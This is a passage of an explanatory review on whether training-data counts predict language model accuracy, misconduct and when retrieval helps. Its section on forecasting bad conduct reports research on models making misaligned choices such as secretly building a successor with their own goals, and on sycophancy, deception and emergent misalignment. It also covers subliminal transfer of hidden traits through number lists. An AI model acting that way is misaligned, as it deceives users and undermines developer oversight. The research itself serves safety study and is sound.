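GPT-4 also decoded more messages correctly when the answer was a likely English sentence (51%) than when it was an unlikely one (13%). Some of its errors were fluent sentences with little connection to the message. For example, it decoded the cipher for "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A later model, GPT-4o, had similar trouble with a shift of 12, getting at most 36% of natural texts and 20% of random ones exactly right, according to *Towards Contamination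 Resistant Benchmarks* (2025).

Models trained to reason before answering do much better. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with a preview version of OpenAI's o1. The model joined first letters correctly 100% of the time and second letters 99.9% of the time. On most of the original tests, it was about as accurate on the rare tasks as on the common ones.

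The effect of frequency returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse order. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well if the answer was a likely sentence, but did better with the more common shift of 13 if the answer was less likely. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also used far more tokens to decode the rarer shift and to join second letters, even when its accuracy on the common and rare versions of a task was almost the same. Counts may therefore help forecast both a reasoning model's errors and how much computation it needs.

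More recent results suggest that a rare shift alone no longer causes many failures. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on 25 seven-letter strings for each of the 25 shifts. Told simply to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44% of them, GPT-4o 80%, and OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, 98.4%. Even if all ten of o3-mini's errors were on the 22 less common shifts, it still decoded 98% of the strings with those shifts. But all the answers were high-probability strings, so the test doesn't show whether unlikely answers still cause errors.

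Models can also favour particular shifts for reasons that may not be visible in a public corpus. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models strings of random letters, which contained no evidence for any shift, and asked which shift had produced them. Every model preferred some shifts to others. These preferences differed between models, so a single table of counts could not predict them all.

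### Tokens that a model has barely seen

A very low count can also cause problems for a single token. Developers choose a model's list of tokens before training, sometimes using a different sample of text from the pretraining corpus. The list can therefore include a token, such as an unusual username, that almost never appears in that corpus. A model represents each token by a set of numbers, which start random and become useful as training adjusts them. If a token hardly ever appears, its numbers stay close to their starting values.

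Researchers with access to the corpus can find these tokens by counting. Those with only the model's weights can look for tokens whose weights resemble those of tokens known to be unused, then ask the model to repeat each one. The model may be unable to repeat such a token, or may respond as if the prompt contained a different word. A count near zero is therefore a useful sign that a prompt containing the token may fail, but few ordinary prompts contain these tokens, and developers can remove them from the vocabulary.

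### Images

Counts also predict how well models recognise and generate images. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied ten versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and 24 models that generate images from text. They collected 4,029 concepts from standard tests, mostly objects and scenes, such as goldfish and abbeys. To count a concept, they searched the training captions for its name and used a program to detect it in the images. They counted only the examples where both methods found the concept, because captions often don't match what their images show.

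For CLIP, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency, much as BLOOM's accuracy did on trivia questions. Each further gain therefore requires more data than the last. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 images of a bird raises accuracy by ten points, another ten points would require 100,000 images. Automatic ratings of how attractive generated images looked followed the same pattern. These results apply to groups of images and do not forecast the outcome for a single image.

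Frequency still predicted performance when the researchers removed the 50 million examples most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million and tested a model trained on the rest. Close resemblance between training and test images therefore probably doesn't fully explain why models do better on common concepts. The researchers also found that the same concepts tend to be common in different image collections, so a proxy corpus may work for images too. Models trained on undisclosed data did significantly worse on a test that the researchers built from rare concepts.

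A picture usually contains several things, and a model may never have seen them together. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected test images whose full combination of objects never occurs in CLIP's training data, although each object does. When CLIP had to find the image that matched a caption, it did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. The researchers could predict its success from the geometric mean of the objects' separate counts:

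average frequency of two objects = √(count of first object × count of second object)

If one object appears 100 times and the other a million times, this average is 10,000. An ordinary average would be about 500,000 and would hide that one object is rare.

For facts, by contrast, Kandpal and colleagues found that separate counts of two entities did not predict accuracy when the entities rarely appeared together. A model that can recognise a goldfish and a bicycle can often recognise a picture of both, but knowing about Dante and about Florence separately doesn't reveal where Dante was born. A co-occurrence count of zero is therefore a much stronger sign of failure for a fact than for a picture. The image test was slightly easier than it sounds, because CLIP may have seen some of the objects together when an image contained three or more.

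CLIP and larger models built on it tend to be more accurate on images that combine familiar pairs of concepts. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measured how much more often two words appear together in captions than they would by chance, using the same logarithm that Jiang and colleagues used for specificity. On artificial images of pairs of concepts, this measure had a correlation of 0.97 with CLIP's accuracy. But the effect was moderate, with a 14% gap in accuracy between the most and least strongly associated 5% of pairs. The correlations were lower, at 0.70 and 0.62, when the larger models answered questions about images. These studies don't show how strong the relation is in the latest models.

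### Invented references

Models sometimes invent academic papers when asked for references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for papers in four fields, without giving them a search tool. Naser searched three scholarly databases for the resulting 69,557 references and classified a reference as hallucinated if it had no close match.

| Field | References classified as hallucinated |
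|---|---|
| Natural language processing (NLP) and AI | 26.6% |
| Biomedical research | 39.4% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% |

Naser attributes this order to the models' training data. AI researchers post many of their papers online for free, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. This explanation is plausible, but Naser inferred each field's coverage rather than measuring it in a training corpus. The databases may also cover some fields better than others. If they omit more engineering papers, more real engineering references will appear to be invented.

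The hallucination rates are also uncertain. Of the references classified as hallucinated, 58% were near matches that Naser calls "probable real". A check of 75 near matches found that 71 were genuine. Counting near matches as real lowers the range across models from 11.4–56.8% to 9.3–23.8%.

The overall rate also seems to combine different kinds of prompt. The hallucination rate was 74.1% for requests for recent papers and 55.0% for seminal ones, but only 41.7% for all references. Other prompts must have lowered the average, probably including those in which Naser gave the models a list of real papers to choose from. The rates for the four fields are therefore a poor guide to how often a model will invent a reference from memory.

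The higher rate for recent papers fits the frequency explanation, since there was less time for them to be mentioned before the training data was collected, and some may have appeared afterward. The equation Smith and colleagues fitted is better evidence because it used a measured number of scholarly works on each topic, although that number is only a substitute for a count from the training data.

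To judge whether a single reference is real, it is more useful to know whether the model repeats it across runs than which field it comes from. References that a model gave in only one of three runs matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave in at least two. Naser tested mostly small and mid-sized models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and left out the largest ones, so the results don't show how often the strongest models invent references.

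### Diagnosis by counting

With counts from the Dolma corpus, the formula that Jia and colleagues used on medical exam questions scored slightly higher than OLMo Instruct 7B, which was trained on that corpus. The formula is a version of naive Bayes, a standard method that treats each symptom as a separate piece of evidence:

score of a diagnosis = how common it is × share of its mentions near symptom 1 × … × share near symptom 5

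In the RedPajama corpus, for example, "double vision" appears near multiple sclerosis 10,611 times and near myasthenia gravis 5,363 times. But multiple sclerosis is mentioned about nine times as often overall, so double vision appears near 0.7% of its mentions, compared with 3.1% for myasthenia gravis. Relative to total mentions, the symptom is therefore more strongly associated with myasthenia gravis, the correct answer.

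The formula got 44.5% of the questions right with counts from RedPajama, a dataset built to imitate LLaMA's training data. LLaMA 65B got 47.0%. Neither this difference nor the one between OLMo and the formula with Dolma counts is statistically significant.

Equal scores don't show that the models rely on counts, because two students can both score 45% by getting different questions right. The Dolma formula and OLMo often succeeded on different questions:

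| | OLMo right | OLMo wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formula right | 24.8% | 21.9% |
| Formula wrong | 19.3% | 34.0% |

OLMo and the formula were both right on 24.8% of the questions, not much more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. OLMo got 53% of the questions right when the formula was right and 36% when the formula was wrong. Some of that difference may exist only because certain questions are easier for any method.

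But when OLMo and the formula were both wrong, they chose the same wrong diagnosis about 40% of the time, compared with 25% if each had picked at random from the four wrong options. Misleading associations in the corpus could explain this, but so could wrong options that are plausible for other reasons. OLMo may make some use of the same associations, but the results don't suggest that it works mainly like the formula.

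OLMo did no better on questions where the counts strongly favored one diagnosis. On 197 questions, the formula gave one diagnosis more than 99% of the total weight. The formula was right on 59.4% of these, while OLMo was right on 40.6%, slightly less than its 45.4% on the other questions. LLaMA 65B did slightly better on questions where the formula gave one diagnosis this much weight (49.6%) than on the rest (45.8%).

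Comparing OLMo's answer with the formula's was more informative. OLMo was right 65% of the time when the two agreed and 31% of the time when they didn't, which gives an AUROC of 0.66. This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct diagnosis, but it is possible only after the model has answered. It would also work if the model didn't use counts, because two independent methods are more likely to agree on the right answer than on the same wrong one.

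The researchers also combined the two methods by keeping the model's answer if it was among the formula's top three and otherwise using the formula's first choice. This raised LLaMA 65B's score from 47.0% to 50.8%, a statistically significant gain. OLMo's score rose from 44.1% to 47.3%, which could be due to chance. Neither model is among the strongest at medical questions, and a model that answers most of them correctly may gain little from the formula, which gets more than half wrong.

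## Can training data forecast bad conduct, such as deception or flattery?

Training data can partly forecast bad conduct, but counting how often the data mentions deception or flattery is little help. Counts can forecast a model's average accuracy on groups of factual questions because many documents that name both Dante and Florence also say he was born there. But a document that mentions deception may describe it, condemn it or be deceptive itself, and each could affect a model differently. Statistics that estimate how training on the text would change a particular model are more useful.

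### Text about AI systems

Web text contains many stories and warnings about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes models misaligned, meaning inclined to act against their developers' intentions. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on an ordinary mixture of text. For the second, they removed most documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining text, and repeated other documents to replace them. For the third and fourth, they added more than seven million AI-written documents each, or about 1% of the training text, in which an AI system faces a difficult decision. The system makes the misaligned choice in one set and the aligned choice in the other.

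The researchers then gave the models similar choices between two options, such as whether to build a successor that follows its developers' goals or one that secretly follows the model's own. The added documents covered 2,671 of these situations but not the other 1,503.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
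| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Counting documents about AI could not have predicted the difference between the last two models. Each covered situation had, on average, 2,780 documents with a misaligned choice and 2,815 with an aligned one, yet one model made the misaligned choice more than five times as often as the other.

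Timing mattered as well as quantity. Adding the documents only near the end of training changed the models' choices more, even with about a tenth as much added text. A total count for the whole corpus would not show when the documents were added.

The evidence that text about misaligned AI does harm is weaker than the evidence that text about aligned AI helps. The misaligned documents raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% in the situations they covered, and not at all in others. Both figures are close to the 50% that guessing between two options would give. After the same post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on the ordinary mixture. The benefit of the aligned documents lasted better. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared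 with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary mixture.

### Measuring a trait inside a model

A model's internal activity can help distinguish text that flatters from text that only mentions flattery. Anthropic researchers introduced one way to do this, called persona vectors, in 2025. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that they prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and compared its activity in the two cases. They did this for evil, hallucination and sycophancy, which is the tendency to flatter people or agree with them. *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists such prompts. One prompt for evil tells the model to show malice and focus on harming people, and its counterpart tells it to be ethical and helpful.

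The activity is a long list of numbers, so the difference between the two averages gives a direction. Suppose the list had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 3) with the evil prompts and (2, −1) with the others. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). To score another text for the trait, a forecaster can run the model on it and project the activity onto this direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A training example with activity (2, 6) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6, while one with activity (4, −1) scores 1.6. The average score over a dataset is a possible warning of what training on it would do.

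*Where is the Mind?* reports that persona vectors predict how a model's personality shifts after fine-tuning on narrow data. Adding a persona vector to a model's activations brings out the corresponding trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait, so the vector has a causal effect on the behaviour.

This kind of forecast needs a model as well as the data, because the direction and the scores both come from the model's activity. Another model would represent the same text with different numbers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the directions for evil and sycophancy also change throughout a model's pretraining, though mostly early on.

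### What the preferred answers have in common

When developers train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, a trait that is more common among the preferred answers may become more common in the model's answers, even if nobody meant to reward it.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used this idea to forecast changes in Llama 3.1 8B. They split the model's activity into many features with a program, and each feature tends to respond to a particular concept. For each pair of answers, a feature scored 1 if it was active only in the preferred answer, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. They averaged these scores over groups of related features.

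A trait's average score, which is its rate in preferred answers minus its rate in rejected ones, can differ greatly from a plain count. Suppose flattery appears in 60% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. It is very common, but its score is zero, so there is no obvious reason for training to increase it. If flattery appears in 15% of the preferred answers and 5% of the rejected ones, it is much rarer, but its score is 0.1.

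The researchers applied the method to preference data developed for Olmo 3. The forecasts matched the changes in the features after training with an R-squared of 0.9, but this fell to 0.58 for forecasts about particular kinds of prompt. The method correctly predicted that the data would make the model more willing to comply with unsafe requests, and more sycophantic when users proposed speculative physics theories. However, the R-squared values come from prompts in the same dataset, and the researchers used the same features to make and check the forecasts, so the values don't show how well the method would predict conduct in unfamiliar situations.

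Reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for good answers, can have a similar side effect. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe it with an equation from evolutionary biology:

change in a trait = covariance of *w* and *s*

Here *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *w* is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a step makes each flattering answer 10% more likely and every other answer 10% less likely. The covariance of *s* and *w* is 0.05, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 55%.

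In a simulation, a trait that never affected the reward still became more common if it tended to accompany good answers, and less common if it tended to accompany bad ones. In another experiment, a small Qwen model trained on arithmetic questions that included a hint from a user, and only correct answers earned a reward. The equation closely tracked changes in how often wrong hints swayed the model. However, it can't forecast those changes, because calculating *w* requires the model's probabilities after the step. The results still suggest that a forecaster should measure how often a trait occurs together with reward.

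### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Sometimes the misconduct that follows training cannot be predicted from the subject of the data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on programming answers that contained security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code and also gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

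Someone who counted the topics in the insecure-code dataset would have found programming, and might have predicted that the model would write worse code. Counting security flaws would have been more informative, but would not have distinguished the harmful dataset from the educational one. The model's conduct apparently depended on the intention that the answers implied.

Other researchers have since produced the effect with risky financial advice and bad advice on car maintenance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also tried answers that people had posted online to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones caused it to a lesser degree. A dataset can therefore cause some misalignment even when readers consider its answers good.

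The researchers then tried to predict which test questions would receive the most harmful answers after fine-tuning. They fitted a formula that predicted each question's harmfulness score using only the model's activity on that question before fine-tuning. R-squared was between 0.2 and 0.5 on questions left out of the fit. This method helps predict which questions will elicit misconduct if a dataset causes it, but not whether a new dataset will cause it.

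A method can also predict a model's shifts well without detecting bad intent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used measurements from the very start of fine-tuning on insecure code to predict how far the model would shift on each test prompt. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.79 with the actual shifts. But measurements for insecure code predicted the shifts from the educational version nearly as well, and vice versa. The method had mostly identified prompts on which either kind of training would shift the model.

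### Traits that leave no visible trace

A dataset can change a model's preferences even when every example looks meaningless. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists and ask for its favourite animal. The student sometimes chooses cats far more often than before, although the lists never mention an animal.

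The original explanation required the teacher and student to start with the same parameters. A small adjustment that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's should then also move the student's parameters towards the teacher's, including those that affect a preference for cats. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a student model trained on a teacher's lists of numbers picks up the teacher's preference for an animal much more strongly when both began from the same model, though a shared starting model isn't necessary. Among Pythia students that shared the teacher's starting model, 97% acquired a stronger preference than any student in a control group. The figure was 19% when the two models differed in both their initial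 parameters and the order of their training data. Among the students that exceeded every control, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points with a shared starting model and 0.8 with different ones. Sharing a starting model gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token instead of its lists of numbers.

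Number frequencies alone carried part of the hidden signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A person couldn't tell from a table of these frequencies that the teacher loved dogs, because the frequencies have that effect only through the way a particular model connects numbers with animals.

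The outcome also depends on how the student is trained and used. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, using an instruction that called the student ChatGPT. The student named wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen. They found no transfer when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set, called a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all parameters, so adapters are not essential, but the conflicting results show that the effect is sensitive to training settings.

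Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast such hidden preferences without training the student. Searches for keywords found nothing in the data, and neither did GPT-4o. The researchers then ran the untrained model on the examples, averaged its internal activity, and added that average to its activity while it answered questions about its favourite things. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

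| Preference | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecast had the right direction for three of the four preferences, but it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan and was completely wrong about New York. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result. Still, the method shows that researchers can use a model to detect something in a dataset that a keyword search or a careful reader would miss.

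### How good are the best forecasts?

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of such forecasts, covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of misconduct, including deception and sycophancy. The task was to predict whether training a given model on a given dataset would make a given kind of misconduct clearly more common. Leading language models read a sample of the data and gave a probability, but they did poorly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65.

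The researchers' own system did better. An AI agent searched each dataset for harmful patterns, and a second step scored how consistently those patterns pushed a model towards each kind of misconduct. A simple formula combined the scores with how often that misconduct had appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model already showed it. The system's AUROC was 0.801 on datasets and more capable models that the researchers had not used to fit the formula.

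The formula's predictions depended mostly on the dataset's highest score, whichever kind of misconduct it measured. Knowing whether the data strongly encourages any kind of bad conduct therefore helps predict sycophancy, which fits the broad effects of training on insecure code.

Individual outcomes remained hard to predict. Misconduct increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would give an average squared error of about 0.172. The system's error was 0.134, only about a fifth lower. Many of the datasets were built to cause a particular failure, and the researchers measured misconduct with multiple-choice questions. When they used the system to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data, models usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in simulated conversations was unclear.

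A trial run on another model may be more informative than reading the data. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models to show each of 24 traits and measured how the other traits changed. Some side effects were surprising, such as models becoming more willing to comply with harmful requests after training for cooperation. The table shows how well several methods predicted the side effects of fine-tuning.

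| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's predictions about itself | 0.23 |

Trial runs are not always the best guide, however. In Chen and colleagues' test, language models that were given the results of the same training on weaker models still made worse forecasts than the system that read the data.

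Counting mentions is less useful for forecasting misconduct than for forecasting factual knowledge, partly because no single statement corresponds to being deceptive. A model can learn Dante's birthplace from sentences that state it, but it can become hostile after training on insecure code that never mentions hostility. There are also far fewer kinds of misconduct than facts to compare, and a web corpus mentions nearly every kind very often. Searching for mentions can still help developers find text to examine or remove, as Tice and colleagues did with documents about AI, but predicting the effect of that text requires a model.

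## Can corpus counts decide when a system should look things up, abstain or be checked?

Counts can help with all three decisions, but mostly as one signal among several. They are most useful after a model has written an answer, because a system can then check whether the names in it ever appear together in the corpus. The counts need to be more accurate when a false alarm does more harm. A needless search takes only a moment, but a needless refusal discards a correct answer and a needless review takes up someone's time.

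### Searching only for rare things

Retrieval means fetching documents and giving them to a model before or while it answers. It can supply facts that the model never learned, but it takes time and costs money, and it can make answers worse. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) created PopQA in *When Not to Trust Language Models* to find out when retrieval helps. They turned Wikidata entries into about 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as who directed a film. They measured each entity's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

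They compared GPT-3's answers with and without the paragraph that a search program ranked highest:

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without retrieval | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, correcting 17% of the answers but turning another 10% from right to wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the corrected cases and only 14% of the cases where retrieval introduced an error. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa, Iso and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such an error. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that George H. W. Bush attended Yale, but it answered "Texas A&M University" when it also received a passage about his presidential library, which is on that university's campus.

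Bad retrieved passages reduce accuracy most on questions about popular entities, because the model would usually have answered those correctly without retrieval. The passages may also be worse for these questions, since *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) reports that passages retrieved for high-frequency queries contained the needed fact less often than those for mid-frequency queries. For example, many documents mention Bush, but few of them are about his education.

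Mallen and colleagues therefore used retrieval only for entities whose popularity was below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each type of question, chosen to maximize accuracy on a development set. A single threshold would have worked less well, because models can often guess the answers to some types of question, such as which country something is in, even for obscure entities. The best version, which combined retrieval with background passages written by GPT-3 itself, scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than the best method that treated all questions alike. Skipping needless searches also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because their answers without retrieval were so often wrong that searching was nearly always better.

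Without knowing the answer, a system can also count something more specific than the entity. Maekawa and colleagues counted how often Wikipedia introductions state a particular kind of fact about an entity, such as where a person studied. Models often knew well-covered facts even about obscure entities. Using this count and the entity count to decide when to retrieve improved accuracy by up to 10.1%.

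These gains may depend on the choice of questions. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six common question sets. They trained a classifier to decide when to search based on how often the question's entities and rarest phrase appear in a large text collection. The table shows the share of responses that contained the right answer. The last column is the share that would have done so if the system had always made the right choice about when to search.

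| Question set | Never search | Always search | Counts decide | Share searched | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 49.8% | 96% | 60.8% |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.0% | 99% | 36.0% |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 4% | 73.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 37.4% | 84% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.0% | 94% | 46.0% |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 96% | 16.4% |

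The classifier searched almost always or almost never, and its accuracy was within 0.6 points of the better fixed policy. Perfect choices about when to search would have scored about 5 to 13 points more than that policy. Measures of the model's own uncertainty came only slightly closer to that score. Mallen and colleagues found that Natural Questions, unlike PopQA, is mostly about popular entities. If nearly all the entities in a question set are common, their counts can't show which questions need a search.

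### Checking each sentence against the corpus

In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use counts twice, before the model starts writing and after each sentence. They tested the system on OLMo 2 models, using infini-gram to search the models' pretraining corpus of about four trillion tokens. In one of their examples, the model has to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*.

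The system picks out the names in the question and looks up how often each appears in the corpus. If the average count is below 1,000, it fetches three Wikipedia passages before the model starts writing. One question asked who directed a film whose title is rare in the corpus, so the system fetched passages, and the model correctly named Xawery Żuławski.

After the model writes each sentence, a separate small language model extracts the sentence's claims, each made up of two entities and the relation between them. The system then counts how often the two entities appear within 1,000 tokens of each other in the corpus. If the count for any pair is zero, the system runs a search and the model rewrites the sentence. In the example, the model wrote that the mother of the director, Xawery Żuławski, was Anna Żuławski, a name that never appears near his. The system left out the invented name and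 searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother", and the model then gave the correct answer, Małgorzata Braunek. Two rival systems searched for a director's name that the model had made up, and they got the same question wrong.

A count of zero is evidence against a claim that two entities are related, because a corpus this large will usually mention related entities together somewhere. A positive count is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. For example, the false claim that Dante was born in Ravenna would pass the check because he died there, and texts about his death mention both names.

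*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable these counts are. The researchers took 700 sentences written by Llama 3.1 8B, counted how often the entities in each appear together in Wikipedia, and checked the sentences by hand. Only 24% of the sentences with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20. A count of zero is therefore a strong sign of error, but a system that relied on these counts alone would still flag some correct sentences and miss some wrong ones.

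In samples of wrong answers from two question sets, Min and colleagues found that their check had flagged 47% and 52% of the false sentences. In most of the ones it missed, the two entities appeared together in the corpus, but the model had given the wrong relation between them. The researchers then tried a stricter check, which also looked for a phrase made of the first entity, the relation and the second entity. This caught 77% and 81% of the false sentences and raised the system's accuracy by just over two points, but it led to 39% to 51% more searches. True claims may often fail this check too, because a corpus can state a fact in other words, but the researchers don't report how often that happened.

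The results for the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, were:

| Method | Exact match | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 20.1% | 0 |
| One search for every question | 23.7% | 1.00 |
| Best rival (SeaKR, which uses the model's internal activity) | 25.3% | 1.39 |
| Check of the question only | 27.6% | 0.76 |
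| Check of each sentence only | 30.2% | 1.82 |
| Both checks | 32.7% | 2.61 |

The sentence check contributes more than the question check. This fits the earlier finding that co-occurrence predicts accuracy better than the frequency of the question's entity alone.

### How much do the counts contribute?

Min and colleagues raised the threshold for the question check from 1,000 mentions to ten million, and accuracy stayed between 32.2% and 32.7%. The exact frequency of the names in the question therefore seems to matter little, and they present this as a sign of robustness. But at a threshold of 1,000, the system already searches for about three-quarters of the questions, so raising the threshold can only affect the remaining quarter. Lower thresholds, such as 10 or 100, would be a better test because they separate rare names from very rare ones.

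The system also raised accuracy less when the names in a question never appeared in the corpus (from 12.8% to 22.8%) than when they appeared more than 5,000 times on average (from 25.9% to 42.6%). These groups contain only 180 and 108 questions, so the difference between the gains is uncertain, but retrieval didn't remove the disadvantage of rare entities. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* found the same for Self-RAG, a retrieval system that scored 60.8% on high-frequency facts and 43.0% on long-tail ones.

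Some of the gain may come from searching more often and with better queries. Searching after every sentence scored only 21.1%, so more searches are not enough on their own. But that method used the model's last sentence as its query, including any mistakes in it. When Min and colleagues made the sentence check flag any pair with fewer than 20 co-occurrences, searches rose from 2.61 to 3.23 per question and accuracy rose to 34.3%. To isolate the value of the counts, they could have compared their system with one that made the same number of searches with the same kind of query, but chose the sentences at random.

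They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5-chat, a 2025 model, using OLMo 2's corpus as a proxy for its secret training data. The table includes F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one. If the expected answer is "Małgorzata Braunek" and the model writes "Małgorzata Braunek, Polish actress", the answer scores 0% on exact match and 67% on F1.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match | 2WikiMultihopQA, F1 | HotpotQA, exact match | HotpotQA, F1 |
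|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 50.1% | 67.0% | 37.7% | 54.5% |
| One search for every question | 51.0% | 70.1% | 42.9% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5-chat's own web search | 48.3% | 69.8% | 19.8% | 33.6% |
| Count-based checks | 59.7% | 73.3% | 48.4% | 62.6% |

Exact match probably exaggerates the count-based system's advantage over web search. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the system leads by 11.4 points on exact match but only 3.5 on F1. Web search does worse than no retrieval on exact match but better on F1. On HotpotQA, web search does badly on both measures. Min and colleagues attribute this to noisy search results, but long answers with extra detail would also score badly on both. Having people grade the answers for correctness would settle the question. The comparison with a single Wikipedia search is more convincing, although the lead there also shrinks under F1, from 8.7 points to 3.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

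Because the system matches exact names, it can also raise a false alarm when a model writes "NYC" and the corpus contains "New York City". Min and colleagues accept this because an unnecessary search does little harm. That reasoning doesn't apply to a system that refuses to answer, or sends the answer to a person, whenever the count is zero.

Events after the corpus was collected cause a worse problem. A company founded last month has a count of zero, so the system will look it up. But if a country has just changed its prime minister, the previous one's name still appears near the country's name thousands of times in the corpus, so an outdated answer passes both checks.

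### Rewarding a model for common pairs

Developers can also use the counts during training, so that nobody has to look anything up when the model answers. Fan and colleagues did this with a method called CorVer. The model writes 16 responses to each training question, and a program counts how often the two main entities in each sentence appear together in Wikipedia. The sentence then receives a small reward or penalty:

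| Co-occurrences | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |

A correct final answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the corpus counts matter much less than whether the answer is correct. Another reward encourages the right format.

CorVer improved accuracy for all six models on all five question sets. For Llama 3.2 3B, average accuracy rose from 30.3% to 37.7%. The same training without the counts reached 32.6%, so the counts account for about five of the seven points gained. Each result comes from a single training run, but an improvement in all 30 cases is unlikely to be due to chance. Training took less than two hours on one GPU, compared with about ten hours for the closest rival, which uses another model to check each sentence.

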